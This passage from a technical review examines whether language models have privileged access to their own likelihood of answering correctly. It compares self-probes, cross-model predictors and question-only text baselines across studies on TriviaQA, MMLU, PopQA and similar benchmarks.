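A's self-prediction advantage is then $d + (q_A - q_B)$, and B's is $d - (q_A - q_B)$. The better network's advantage is too large and the other's too small by the same amount, so their average is $d$. Real scores aren't exactly additive, but the average is a better estimate of $d$ than either comparison alone.

### Two models with different pretraining data

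Kadavath and colleagues ran the first test of this kind on two models with the same architecture and 12 billion weights each. They pretrained model A on four copies of a high-quality dataset, and model B on one copy of it mixed with a larger, lower-quality collection of web text. They then trained a P(IK) head for each model on TriviaQA. The two models mostly got the same test questions right, so the researchers looked at the 650 questions that only A answered correctly and the 826 that only B did.

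| Average P(IK) | Only A is right | Only B is right |
|---|---|---|
| A's head | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| B's head | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each head's average predicted chance of success was higher on the questions its own model got right than on those it got wrong, by 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B. A perfect head would have predicted 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. All four averages were below 0.5, even those for the questions the models got right.

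These averages don't show that the heads use information from inside their models. A's head was trained on A's results and B's head on B's, so if A did well on questions about opera, its head could have learned that from the results. Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained a head from each network on each model's results, which gave four heads. The table shows their AUROCs.

| Network the head starts from | Predicting A's results | Predicting B's results |
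|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

Starting from the model's own network helped by 0.026 for B and made no difference for A. The researchers found similar results when they kept only the questions on which the models differed.

The lopsided result could arise if B's network were better than A's by 0.013 and each model had an advantage of 0.013 when predicting itself. The two effects would cancel for A and add up to 0.026 for B, which matches the table. But the figures fit equally well if B has some access to its own state and A has none, and a test with only two models can't distinguish these explanations. The researchers also gave no error bars. In any case, the average advantage of 0.013 is tiny compared with the 0.36 by which these heads beat chance, so nearly everything the heads learned was also available to the other network.

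### Predicting behaviour instead of correctness

Binder and colleagues found a much larger advantage when models predicted behaviour. They fine-tuned models on 30,000 examples to answer questions about what they themselves would do, such as whether the next number they wrote in a sequence would be even, or what the second character of their reply would be. The models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. The researchers trained on six datasets and tested on six others, but the models had to predict the same kinds of property in both.

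They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own behaviour. Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour slightly, so they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the behaviour of this fine-tuned Llama rather than the original, which should have given GPT-4o a small advantage. They then did the same with the roles reversed.

| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama's behaviour | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
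| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, by about 15 percentage points on average. GPT-4o was the more capable model overall, so a lack of capability doesn't explain why it predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself. A lack of data doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples.

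Models trained to predict their own behaviour also gave more accurate probabilities, even though the training used only each model's most likely reply. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter is "a". On a task of this type, the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 8.7 points after self-prediction training, 21.3 after training on another model's behaviour, and 23.0 with no training.

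GPT-3.5, the weakest model Binder and colleagues tested, beat its outside predictor by only 0.8 points. When a property depended on a long response, such as the sentiment of a film review the model would write, the models did no better than always guessing the most common outcome. This fits the researchers' idea of self-simulation, because a review is too long to simulate before writing anything.

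They also asked models to predict whether a model would change its answer in response to a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?". Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%, so Llama no longer had an advantage in predicting itself. This test is closer to predicting correctness than predicting the second character of a reply is, because how firmly a model holds an answer should depend partly on whether it knows the answer.

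Later experiments on behaviour have had mixed results. In *Strangers to Themselves*, an outside model's predictions correlated at 0.28 with the models' behaviour, and the models' own predictions at 0.19. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a model's explanations of its own answers had an advantage even over explanations from stronger models. Some of that advantage might come from written reasoning that only the model itself could see, but it also held for the Gemma 3 family, which doesn't produce such reasoning.

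Knowing more facts helps an outside model predict whether another model's reply is right, but not what the reply's second character will be.

### When the predictor can see the answer

A predictor's knowledge matters most when it reads the answer before estimating whether it is right. Kapoor and colleagues trained estimators that do this, and found that one built on Mistral 7B had a higher AUROC for LLaMA-2 7B's answers than one built on LLaMA-2 7B itself. They concluded that such estimates are probably not specific to a model. They also suggested that one strong open model could supply confidence estimates for many others, including closed ones, given a small set of graded answers.

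The result supports the practical lesson, but the conclusion about self-knowledge is less certain. LLaMA could have some access to its own state and still predict its own correctness less well than Mistral does, if Mistral's edge as a network is larger than LLaMA's gain from predicting itself.

Xiao and colleagues ran the test in both directions on two larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, which have the same number of layers and hidden states of the same width, so LoRA fine-tuning should affect them in similar ways. Each model wrote free-form answers to MMLU exam questions, and another model with access to the correct answers graded them. They fine-tuned both models on about 10,000 graded answers from each and tested them on about 3,500 more. They measured confidence as the probability that the fine-tuned model gave to "yes" when asked if the answer was correct. In a second version,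 they left out the answer and asked whether the named model would respond correctly, so the target was P(IK).

| Predictor | What it reads | AUROC on Qwen's results | AUROC on Llama's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Question and answer | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Question and answer | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Question only | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | Question only | 0.732 | 0.747 |

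When the predictors could read the answer, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did, and it judged Llama's answers better than its own. Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's lead to its greater knowledge of the subjects, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%.

The average of the two self-prediction advantages is −0.017, so having written the answer seems, if anything, to have been a slight disadvantage. One plausible reason is that a model that has learned something false will give it as an answer and then rate it as likely to be right, while a different model may have learned the truth. Kadavath and colleagues had already noted that models tend to rate their own samples as more plausible.

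The effect of the predictor's ability is clearest within one family of models. The 4-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 judged its own answers with 68.7% accuracy, while the 27-billion-weight version judged those same answers with 83.1% accuracy. The 27-billion version also judged the 12-billion version's answers more accurately than the 12-billion version did.

Fine-tuning might hide self-knowledge that a model had beforehand, so Xiao and colleagues had five smaller models judge their own and one another's answers without fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, but it did worst on its own, with an AUROC of 0.794 compared with 0.819 to 0.844 on the other models' answers. Across all pairings, the average AUROC was 0.685 when a model judged itself and 0.694 when it judged another. Both averages weight every model equally as judge and as target, so differences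 in ability cancel.

### Before there is an answer

A predictor that reads only the question can't check an answer, so greater knowledge of the subject should help less and a model's own state should matter more. Xiao and colleagues argue that any internal confidence a model has should show up here. They found that the two large models predicted about equally well. For Qwen's results, the predictor built on Qwen was 83.1% accurate and the one built on Llama 82.8%. For Llama's results, the figures were 78.2% and 77.6%. They concluded that self-knowledge brought no noticeable advantage.

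Accuracy is a poor way to compare the predictors. Qwen gets about 83.5% of MMLU questions right and Llama about 78.3%, so always predicting "yes" would be that accurate for each model. None of the four predictors clearly beats this baseline. They could differ considerably in how well they rank the questions and still tie on accuracy, because few questions are so hard that the best guess is "no".

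AUROC doesn't have this problem, and it gives a slightly different result. Based on the table above, Qwen's self-prediction advantage in AUROC with the question alone is 0.031 and Llama's is −0.006, for an average of about 0.013. The table below shows the average for each pair of models, including two pairs of smaller models that Xiao and colleagues tested and the two Anthropic models from 2022.

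| Pair of models | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 12B models A and B (Kadavath and colleagues) | +0.013 | |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B (Xiao and colleagues) | +0.013 | −0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B (Xiao and colleagues) | +0.009 | −0.014 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B (Xiao and colleagues) | +0.005 | |

All four averages are positive when the predictor sees only the question, and both are negative when it also sees the answer. We would expect this if a model's own state held a little extra information about its chances of being right, and if another model were better at catching its mistakes after it answered. But the evidence is weak. With 3,500 test questions, a single AUROC of this size has a standard error of about 0.01, so none of these averages is convincing on its own. The rows also aren't independent, because the same models and questions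 appear in more than one.

### One predictor for eight models

Xiao and colleagues trained a shared predictor by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on eight models' graded answers, with the answering model's name in the prompt. They compared it with eight specialists, each trained on one model's answers. On MMLU, the shared predictor had an average AUROC of 0.866 and the specialists 0.825. On TriviaQA, the averages were 0.901 and 0.869. The shared predictor had the higher AUROC for all eight models on both datasets.

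The shared predictor even worked for a model absent from its training. On answers from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, its AUROC was 0.876, against 0.853 for a specialist trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. Results were similar outside question answering, on a task where models turn a request into a database query. For Qwen2.5-7B's queries, the shared predictor reached 0.891 and the specialist reached 0.838.

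Two features of the design limit what this result shows about self-knowledge. First, the researchers built the specialists on Qwen3-8B too, so only one of the eight predicted whether its own base model was right. That specialist had an AUROC of 0.835, against 0.867 for the shared predictor. Second, the shared predictor saw as many training examples as all the specialists combined, which was eight times as many as each one saw. Training the specialists for longer didn't close the gap, but it gave them no new examples.

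Qwen3-8B's own record was therefore less useful for predicting its correctness than the records of seven other models. This is strong evidence for a general skill of judging answers, but weaker evidence against privileged access, because the shared predictor was also built on Qwen3-8B and could have used the same internal information as the specialist.

Most of what the shared predictor learned applied across models. In a version that saw only the letter of the chosen option, removing the model's name from the prompt lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847, still above the 0.810 of a specialist in the same setting.

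### Questions that divide the models

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that comparisons on whole test sets could hide self-knowledge. They trained probes on three open models of similar size, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model answered. A self-probe reads the hidden states of the model whose correctness it predicts. An outside probe trains on the same grades but reads another model's hidden states. The researchers compared the self-probe with the best outside probe, which is a stricter test than a comparison with a single outside probe.

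Their datasets test factual recall (TriviaQA, Mintaka, and HotpotQA without its supporting paragraphs) and maths (MATH and GSM1K). On the full datasets, Llama and Qwen had no advantage in predicting their own correctness. Gemma had an advantage of about 0.02 on factual questions, but its hidden states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' correctness, so they were probably just better for building probes. In maths, outside probes did as well as self-probes for every model.

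The researchers begin their explanation with how often two models are both right or both wrong on the same question. Of 10,000 TriviaQA questions, Gemma and Llama differed in correctness on 1,588, Gemma and Qwen on 2,238, and Llama and Qwen on 2,320. Across the datasets, a pair of models agreed in this way on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems.

Suppose that models A and B each get 60 of 100 questions right. Both are right on 50, both are wrong on 30, and each is the only one right on another 10. This 80% agreement makes an outside probe appear to have good information about whether a model will be right.

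| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 50 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 30 |

Suppose that a probe on B's hidden states detects perfectly whether B will be right, and detects nothing else. If we use it to predict whether A will be right, it is correct on 80 of the 100 questions. It predicts "yes" for 50 of the 60 that A gets right (83%) and "no" for 30 of the 40 that A gets wrong (75%). The AUROC of a yes-or-no score is the average of these two rates, which is 0.79. The real probes in the experiment scored between about 0.73 and 0.81 on the factual datasets, so a probe could reach that level without any information specific to A.

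Agreement between the models also shrinks any real advantage in AUROC. AUROC compares each question that A gets right with each one it gets wrong, which makes 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. Only 10 × 10 = 100 of these pairs, or 4%, contain two questions on which one model is right and the other is wrong. If the self-probe ranked those pairs correctly 3 percentage points more often than the outside probe and did equally well on the rest, its AUROC on the full set would be only 0.001 higher, which a test set of this size could not detect. The real effect might be larger, because another 800 pairs contain one such question, but it would still be hard to detect.

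Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the probes only on the disagreement subset, the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. They still trained the probes on all the questions. The table gives the self-prediction advantage in AUROC, averaged over layers, from a version of the experiment that added a larger model, Qwen3-32B. An asterisk marks a statistically significant advantage.

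| Model predicted | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034* | +0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032* | +0.018* | +0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015* | +0.015* | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022* | +0.015* | −0.009 |

On factual questions, nine of the twelve advantages are significant and none is clearly negative. On MATH, all four are slightly negative. On GSM1K, when the researchers used each probe's best layer instead of the average, outside probes beat the self-probes of the three smaller models by 0.09 to 0.145. Those figures are rough because GSM1K has only 1,000 problems, and any two of the smaller models disagreed on 142 to 216 of them.

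The factual advantage is close to zero in the early layers and becomes reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15 onwards. With each probe's best layer, it reached 0.081 for Gemma on TriviaQA. Ashuach and colleagues interpret the growth with depth as a sign that the advantage comes from the model's attempt to retrieve a fact, which builds up over the layers.

The size of the advantage also depends on which outside models are in the comparison. In the main experiment, which had only the three smaller models, the advantage was significant for every model on every factual dataset. When Qwen3-32B was added as a possible outside source, two of those nine results, both on Mintaka, were no longer significant. An even better outside model might make more of them nonsignificant. Song and colleagues' criterion for privileged access requires a self-probe to beat every outside source that takes no more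 computation.

### How well the self-probes do on these questions

An advantage of 0.02 could separate two good predictors or two useless ones. We can roughly estimate how good the probes were because Ashuach and colleagues also give each advantage as a share of the distance between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the advantage of 0.034 was 6.8% of that distance. The distance was therefore 0.034/0.068, or 0.50, so the outside probe had an AUROC of 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53.

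The same calculation for the other factual results puts the self-probes between about 0.48 and 0.57. Using each probe's best layer raises this to between about 0.53 and 0.61. So on questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong, a probe on a model's own hidden states can barely tell whether that model will be right. The researchers acknowledge that scores on these subsets are much lower than on the full datasets, and suggest that models differ mostly on questions they are unsure about.

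The two heads from 2022 were about as weak. On questions that only one of their two models got right, each head's scores averaged about 0.06 higher when its own model was the correct one. The standard deviation of the scores isn't published, but if the scores within each group were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25, that difference would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.57. Two very different experiments, one with fully fine-tuned heads and one with probes on frozen models, suggest that a model's own network contains a weak but detectable signal of whether it will be right on factual questions that divide it from its peers.

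### Does the subset handicap the outside probe?

The disagreement subset may exaggerate even this small advantage. An outside probe trains on the full dataset, where A and B agree four times out of five, so it learns to treat signs in B's hidden states that B will be right as signs that A will be right too. On the disagreement subset, B is right exactly when A is wrong, so these signs push the probe toward the wrong prediction.

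The probe that perfectly detects B's success has an AUROC of 0.79 for A's results on the full set. On the disagreement subset, its AUROC is 0, far worse than guessing, because it predicts success on every question that A gets wrong and failure on every question that A gets right.

The measured gap therefore includes both the self-probe's gain from any private signal in A's hidden states and the outside probe's loss from any private signal in B's. If the two models were equally strong and their signals equally good, a predictor that judged only how hard each question was would score 0.5 on the subset, and the self-probe would score as far above 0.5 as the outside probe scored below it. Half the gap would then come from the outside probe's handicap, and without it Gemma's gap on TriviaQA would shrink from 0.034 to 0.017.

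Ashuach and colleagues saw part of this problem. They did not retrain the probes on the disagreement subset, because an outside probe could then have learned to flip B's signal and would have looked better than it should. But without retraining, the reversal lowers the outside probe's score.

They also reply to the objection that the disagreement questions are harder, and that harder questions might change the hidden states in a way that favours self-probes. They argue that, if so, both kinds of probe should get worse by a similar amount, but the outside probes got much worse while the self-probes kept a consistent advantage. This is a reasonable answer to the difficulty objection, but it doesn't address the reversed signal, which would also make the outside probes fall further than the self-probes.

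The maths results are a better defence. The models disagreed about as often on maths as on factual questions, so if the scoring method alone produced the gap, it should have produced one on maths too. The reversal can lower an outside probe's score only if B's hidden states contain information about B's own success beyond what they reveal about the question. A gap on factual questions therefore implies that at least one model in the pair has such information, and each of the three smaller models showed a gap when it was the target. The objection reduces the factual advantage, perhaps by half, but it doesn't eliminate it or explain why there was no gap on maths.

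A fairer comparison would use an outside model that doesn't answer questions and so has no successes of its own to mislead the probe. Ashuach and colleagues included one, a sentence-embedding model with 8 billion weights. On the full factual datasets, where nothing is reversed, the self-probes had a small advantage over it. This is consistent with a faint private signal, but the advantage could also arise because an embedding model represents the questions less fully than a model trained to answer them.

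## How much can be predicted from the question alone?

A P(IK) head predicts from the question alone, but its input is the answering network's internal representation of that question. To measure how much the network contributes, researchers train a second predictor on the same questions and grades, using only the question's text. If this text classifier does as well as the head, the head's score is not evidence that the head learned anything about the model.

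The text classifier also trains on the model's grades, so it can learn which subjects the model is weak in. It therefore controls for what an outsider could learn from the model's record, and anything the head adds should come from the network.

How much can be predicted depends on which text classifier researchers choose. A second language model can answer some of the questions itself, which complicates the comparison. A small text encoder avoids this problem, but it may miss things that any large model would detect, such as whether the person in the question is famous.

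### Shortcuts in the datasets

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a small encoder to find out how much of the published success at predicting wrong answers comes from the questions. Their encoder, sBERT, turns a text into a vector and has 22.7 million weights, about 350 times fewer than Llama-3-8B. They trained a classifier on its vectors to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly, and a probe on Llama's own hidden states to do the same. If $A$ is the AUROC, they estimate the model's self-awareness as

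$$A_{\text{model}} \approx A_{\text{question and model}} - A_{\text{question}}$$

They describe three ways in which a classifier can succeed without any information about the model's state:

- **Subject.** On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, Llama gets nearly everything right in some subjects and nearly everything wrong in others. Recognising the subject is then enough for a good prediction.
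- **Form of the question.** A model that guesses between two options is right half the time, but a guess at an open question is almost always wrong.
- **Incomplete answer keys.** If the key gives only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the grader will mark other correct answers as wrong. A classifier can learn which kinds of question have this problem.

Seo and colleagues then made the shortcuts harder to use by removing questions with only two possible answers from some datasets and splitting others so that the test questions came from subjects absent from training. The last column, which is not in the paper, shows the encoder's lead over chance (0.5) as a share of the probe's lead.

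| Dataset | Version | Encoder's AUROC | Probe's AUROC | Encoder's share of the probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 84% |
| ParaRel | New subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 | 37% |
| Mintaka | Original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 62% |
| Mintaka | New subjects, no two-option questions | 0.616 | 0.728 | 51% |
| HotpotQA | Original | 0.684 | 0.806 | 60% |
| HotpotQA | No two-option questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 23% |
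| Explain (long answers) | Original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 56% |
| Explain (long answers) | New subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 | 64% |

On the original datasets, a tiny encoder with no access to Llama achieved more than half of the probe's lead. (The HotpotQA baseline is 0.701 elsewhere in the paper, which would make the encoder's share 66%.) Making the shortcuts harder to use lowered both scores. The encoder's score fell more on the three datasets with short answers, so the probe's margin grew, but on long answers the margin shrank from 0.153 to 0.067. Results were similar for a Llama model with 70 billion weights, whose probe beat the encoder by only 0.029 on the original ParaRel and by 0.154 on new subjects.

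The subtraction gives only a rough estimate because the two kinds of information overlap, and it counts all of the overlap as information from the question. Seo and colleagues also had Llama answer in one word and used the probabilities of its most likely first tokens as a confidence score. On the harder version of Mintaka, this score had an AUROC of 0.755, or 0.255 above chance, and the encoder was 0.116 above chance. If these gains simply added up, a predictor with both kinds of information would reach 0.87, but the best combination of hidden states and one-word confidence reached 0.749.

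The one-word confidence beat the probe on the harder versions of Mintaka, ParaRel and HotpotQA, even though a single number can't hold much detail about a question's subject or form. This suggests that the confidence reflects something about the model as well as the question. It could still depend on the question's difficulty, since a model is likely to be less certain on harder questions.

Some tests of self-knowledge have correct answers that don't depend on the model being tested. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether 20 models could identify unanswerable questions, and concluded that the models had an intrinsic capacity for self-knowledge. Seo and colleagues object that the labels are the same for every model. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" counts as unanswerable whether a small model, a large model or a person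 is asked, so a perfect score requires only understanding the question.

### Probes on new kinds of question

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, compared probes with a stronger text classifier on six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They took the hidden state $h$ at the question's last token and averaged it separately over the questions the model went on to get right and those it got wrong. The difference between the averages gives a direction, $w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$, and a question's score is its position along that direction:

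$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score isn't a probability, so the researchers measured only AUROC.

Their text classifier was a logistic regression on vectors of 3,072 numbers from an OpenAI embedding model. They also asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They trained the probe and the text classifier on TriviaQA, then tested both without retraining on other TriviaQA questions and five other datasets. The table gives AUROCs. The first three columns of figures are averages over the six models, calculated from the paper's results.

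| Test questions | Text classifier | Stated confidence | Probe | Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | Probe, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
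| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

On new TriviaQA questions, the text classifier's AUROC was about 0.05 higher than the probe's for five of the six models, so the probe's AUROC of 0.73 to 0.80 on those models is not evidence of self-knowledge. For Llama 3.3 70B, the probe did better, scoring 0.826 to the text classifier's 0.759. The comparison slightly favored the text classifier, which could fit a separate weight for each of its 3,072 inputs, while the researchers deliberately kept the probe simple to test whether one direction was enough.

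The probe usually did better on the other datasets, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about the model's own abilities that the text embeddings lack. The arithmetic result shows why this doesn't follow. The difficulty of a question like "What is 5 plus 2?" is visible in the size of the numbers and the operation. A text classifier could easily learn these cues from arithmetic questions, but would not be expected to learn them from trivia. The probe had an advantage because its direction remained predictive when the subject changed. That direction might represent how likely this model is to succeed, or how easy the question is for models in general. A probe on another language model would help to separate the two, but the comparison did not include one.

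The most confident correct answers also fit the second interpretation. When asked for birth years, Mistral 7B gave its highest-scoring correct answers for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which most models would know.

The probe's advantage was also less consistent than the paper's text suggests. The paper describes the probe as the strongest method on Olympic medals by 4 to 15 points, but in its results the text classifier was ahead for Qwen 2.5 7B (0.622 against 0.586), and the probe led by less than one point for Mistral 7B. On arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence scored 0.913, against 0.835 for the probe. Several other models had an AUROC of almost exactly 0.5 for stated confidence, as would happen if they gave nearly every question the same number.

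On GSM8K, none of the three methods did much better than chance for any model. Training the probe on more trivia questions didn't help, and it reached roughly its full performance with 2,560 examples. The problem was transfer between datasets, because directions learned on each dataset, including GSM8K, worked reasonably well on new questions from the same dataset. Most directions learned on the smaller datasets were nearly at right angles to one another, which suggests that a probe often picks up cues specific to its training data.

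Probes did not consistently improve with model size. The 70-billion-weight model had the best probe on TriviaQA and Olympic medals, but Mistral 7B matched it on cities and four smaller models beat it on birth years. The study included only one model of that size, so its advantages could come from its family or training instead.

### A margin that varies between models

Models of similar size can differ sharply in how much their hidden states add to what the question's text predicts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compares the accuracy of a probe on the hidden states with the best of four baselines. One uses the words in the question, one uses simple numerical features of the text, one adds the subject, and the last adds the expected difficulty assigned when the question was written.

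Kazei also built a set of 784 questions, ConfabQA, to remove a common shortcut. Many test sets mix easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ends. A classifier can then predict that the model will be wrong whenever a question mentions a recent year. ConfabQA adds obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. Qwen3-1.7B got 62% of the well-known questions right, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of those about recent events.

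On ConfabQA, the probe on Qwen3-1.7B was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline, which is within the variation between test splits. On the obscure questions alone, the probe was less accurate than the baseline. The probe also had a slight advantage because Kazei took the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four options for the baseline.

The results were different on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame. Kazei balanced the data so that half the answers were right.

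| Model | Probe's margin over the best baseline on PopQA |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 points |

Size alone doesn't explain Llama's large margin, since the larger Qwen model had a small one. About 83% of Llama's margin remained when Kazei excluded the questions that Llama refused to answer, so the probe was not mainly detecting refusals. Most of the signal also carried over between datasets without retraining. Kazei notes that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, and that the reports on the other two model families in the study describe nothing similar. This may explain the difference, but the experiment did not test it.

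The baselines could not detect whether an unfamiliar name was famous, so part of Llama's margin may come from general knowledge of which people are obscure. This can't easily explain the whole margin, because Qwen's hidden states could have supplied the same information but added only 4.4 points. The comparison is also limited because Kazei ran Llama on a single sample of 800 questions, against about 2,200 for Qwen3-1.7B, and used Qwen3-1.7B to judge every model's answers.

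### Asking twenty models whether they can answer

Moran and Whiting collected yes-or-no answers from 20 frontier models without training them on grades, so the answers show what models report by default. The researchers used factor analysis to find how many different judgements the answers reflected.

The analysis starts by measuring how similar two models' answers are. An ordinary correlation is misleading because one model may simply say yes more often. For example, one model might say yes to 80 of 100 questions and the other to only 30, all of them among the first model's 80.

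| | Cautious model: yes | Cautious model: no |
|---|---|---|
| Bold model: yes | 30 | 50 |
| Bold model: no | 0 | 20 |

The ordinary correlation is only 0.33, even though both models could be ranking the questions in the same order but using different thresholds. The tetrachoric correlation estimates how closely the models' underlying scores agree, regardless of their thresholds. It is 1 in this example because whenever the models disagree, the bold one says yes and the cautious one says no. It would be lower if the cautious model also said yes to some questions that the bold one rejected.

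Moran and Whiting calculated this correlation for every pair of models and looked for the smallest number of hidden scales, or factors, that could explain the pattern. They compared the result with data in which each model's answers were shuffled. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages that they turned into a factual test by removing the passages, one factor explained about 55% of the variation in confidence. One factor was also the strongest on exam questions (MMLU-Pro) and legal questions, but less clearly, and there were three or four factors in total. On maths and scientific coding there was no single shared scale, and the data violated the method's assumptions, so they treat those results as exploratory.

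A shared confidence scale could still be useful if it tracked what models can do. On SQuAD, its correlation with the corresponding performance scale was 0.59 over all questions, but 0.23 after the researchers removed questions on which nearly all the models agreed. They then tested whether differences in confidence between models predicted differences in performance. If so, a model that says yes should do better than one that says no. On a scale from −1 to 1, this relationship averaged only 0.037 on SQuAD. It vanished when they compared only models with similar accuracy, so the small effect came from stronger models saying yes more often.

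Competition maths problems seemed to be an exception, with an average of 0.072 that remained for equally accurate models. The effect came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model was trained in long reasoning, where the median was 0.129. The reasoning models had often solved the problem before saying whether they could, which Moran and Whiting don't count as self-assessment. Pairs of two reasoning models showed no significant effect.

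Moran and Whiting asked a few models the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as a confidence score. They compared this score with the average of all the models' answers and with a classifier based only on surface features of the question, such as its length and certain words.

| Benchmark and model | Model's own confidence | Average of all models' confidence | Question-text classifier |
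|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 |
| OmniMath, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 |
| Scientific coding, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 |

These are AUROCs for predicting whether the named model would be right. The average confidence of all the models, each rating itself, predicted this better than the named model's own confidence in six of the seven cases and equally well in the other. For example, the 20 models' average was a better predictor of whether Claude 3 Haiku would answer a SQuAD question correctly than Haiku's own confidence was.

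Moran and Whiting say that the difficulty of factual questions can be judged from their wording, but their own text classifier was close to chance on SQuAD. Its features may have been too crude. Models may also share knowledge about which facts are obscure, which simple features like length cannot capture. If so, much of what can be predicted from the question can be predicted only by a system that knows a lot about the world.

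### Confidence follows difficulty even when the answer is right

The control has a further weakness, because a model's own uncertainty also tends to rise with how hard a question is for other models. Bao and colleagues found this on two sets of competition maths problems, using four untrained signals. These were their rewording test (inconsistency in the table below), answer entropy, the length of the solution and the average uncertainty over its tokens. Answer entropy is how spread out the answers are when the model solves the same problem several times. The table gives each signal's rank correlation with difficulty for the other models.

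| Signal | All problems, E2H-AMC | All problems, HARP | Only problems the model got right | Only problems the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.486 | 0.179 |
| Answer entropy | 0.508 | 0.509 | 0.437 | 0.138 |
| Solution length | 0.489 | 0.573 | 0.535 | 0.211 |
| Token uncertainty | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.142 | 0.164 |

The last two columns average over both datasets. Among problems that a model solved, the first three signals still rose clearly with the number of other models that failed. Inconsistency also correlated with difficulty outside maths, at between 0.24 and 0.48 for each of three models on each of reading comprehension, logic and exam questions.

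The "right" group may include both a problem the model solves 95% of the time and one it solves 55% of the time, and the model's signals should show more uncertainty on the second. Part of the correlation in that group may therefore reflect the model's own chance of success, which tends to be lower on problems that other models fail.

A text classifier that estimates how hard a question is could match much of the performance of a head that reads only its model's uncertainty, so a tie between the two doesn't rule out that the model has self-knowledge.

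### Holding difficulty constant

One way around the overlap is to compare questions of similar difficulty. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used the subject's fame as a stand-in for difficulty. It asked eight models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 on 200 PopQA questions, half about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views and half about those with the fewest. The models also saw a document with a wrong answer, because the study mainly examined how they handle conflicting information.

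Across all questions, confidence correlated with fame at 0.305. Models tended to state 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Within the obscure half, confidence did not correlate with fame (−0.005), but it did correlate, at 0.134, with whether the model had known the answer before seeing the document. That correlation explains about 2% of the variation in confidence. Jeripity Venkata presents this as a modest sign of self-knowledge that Moran and Whiting's difficulty-based account leaves out.

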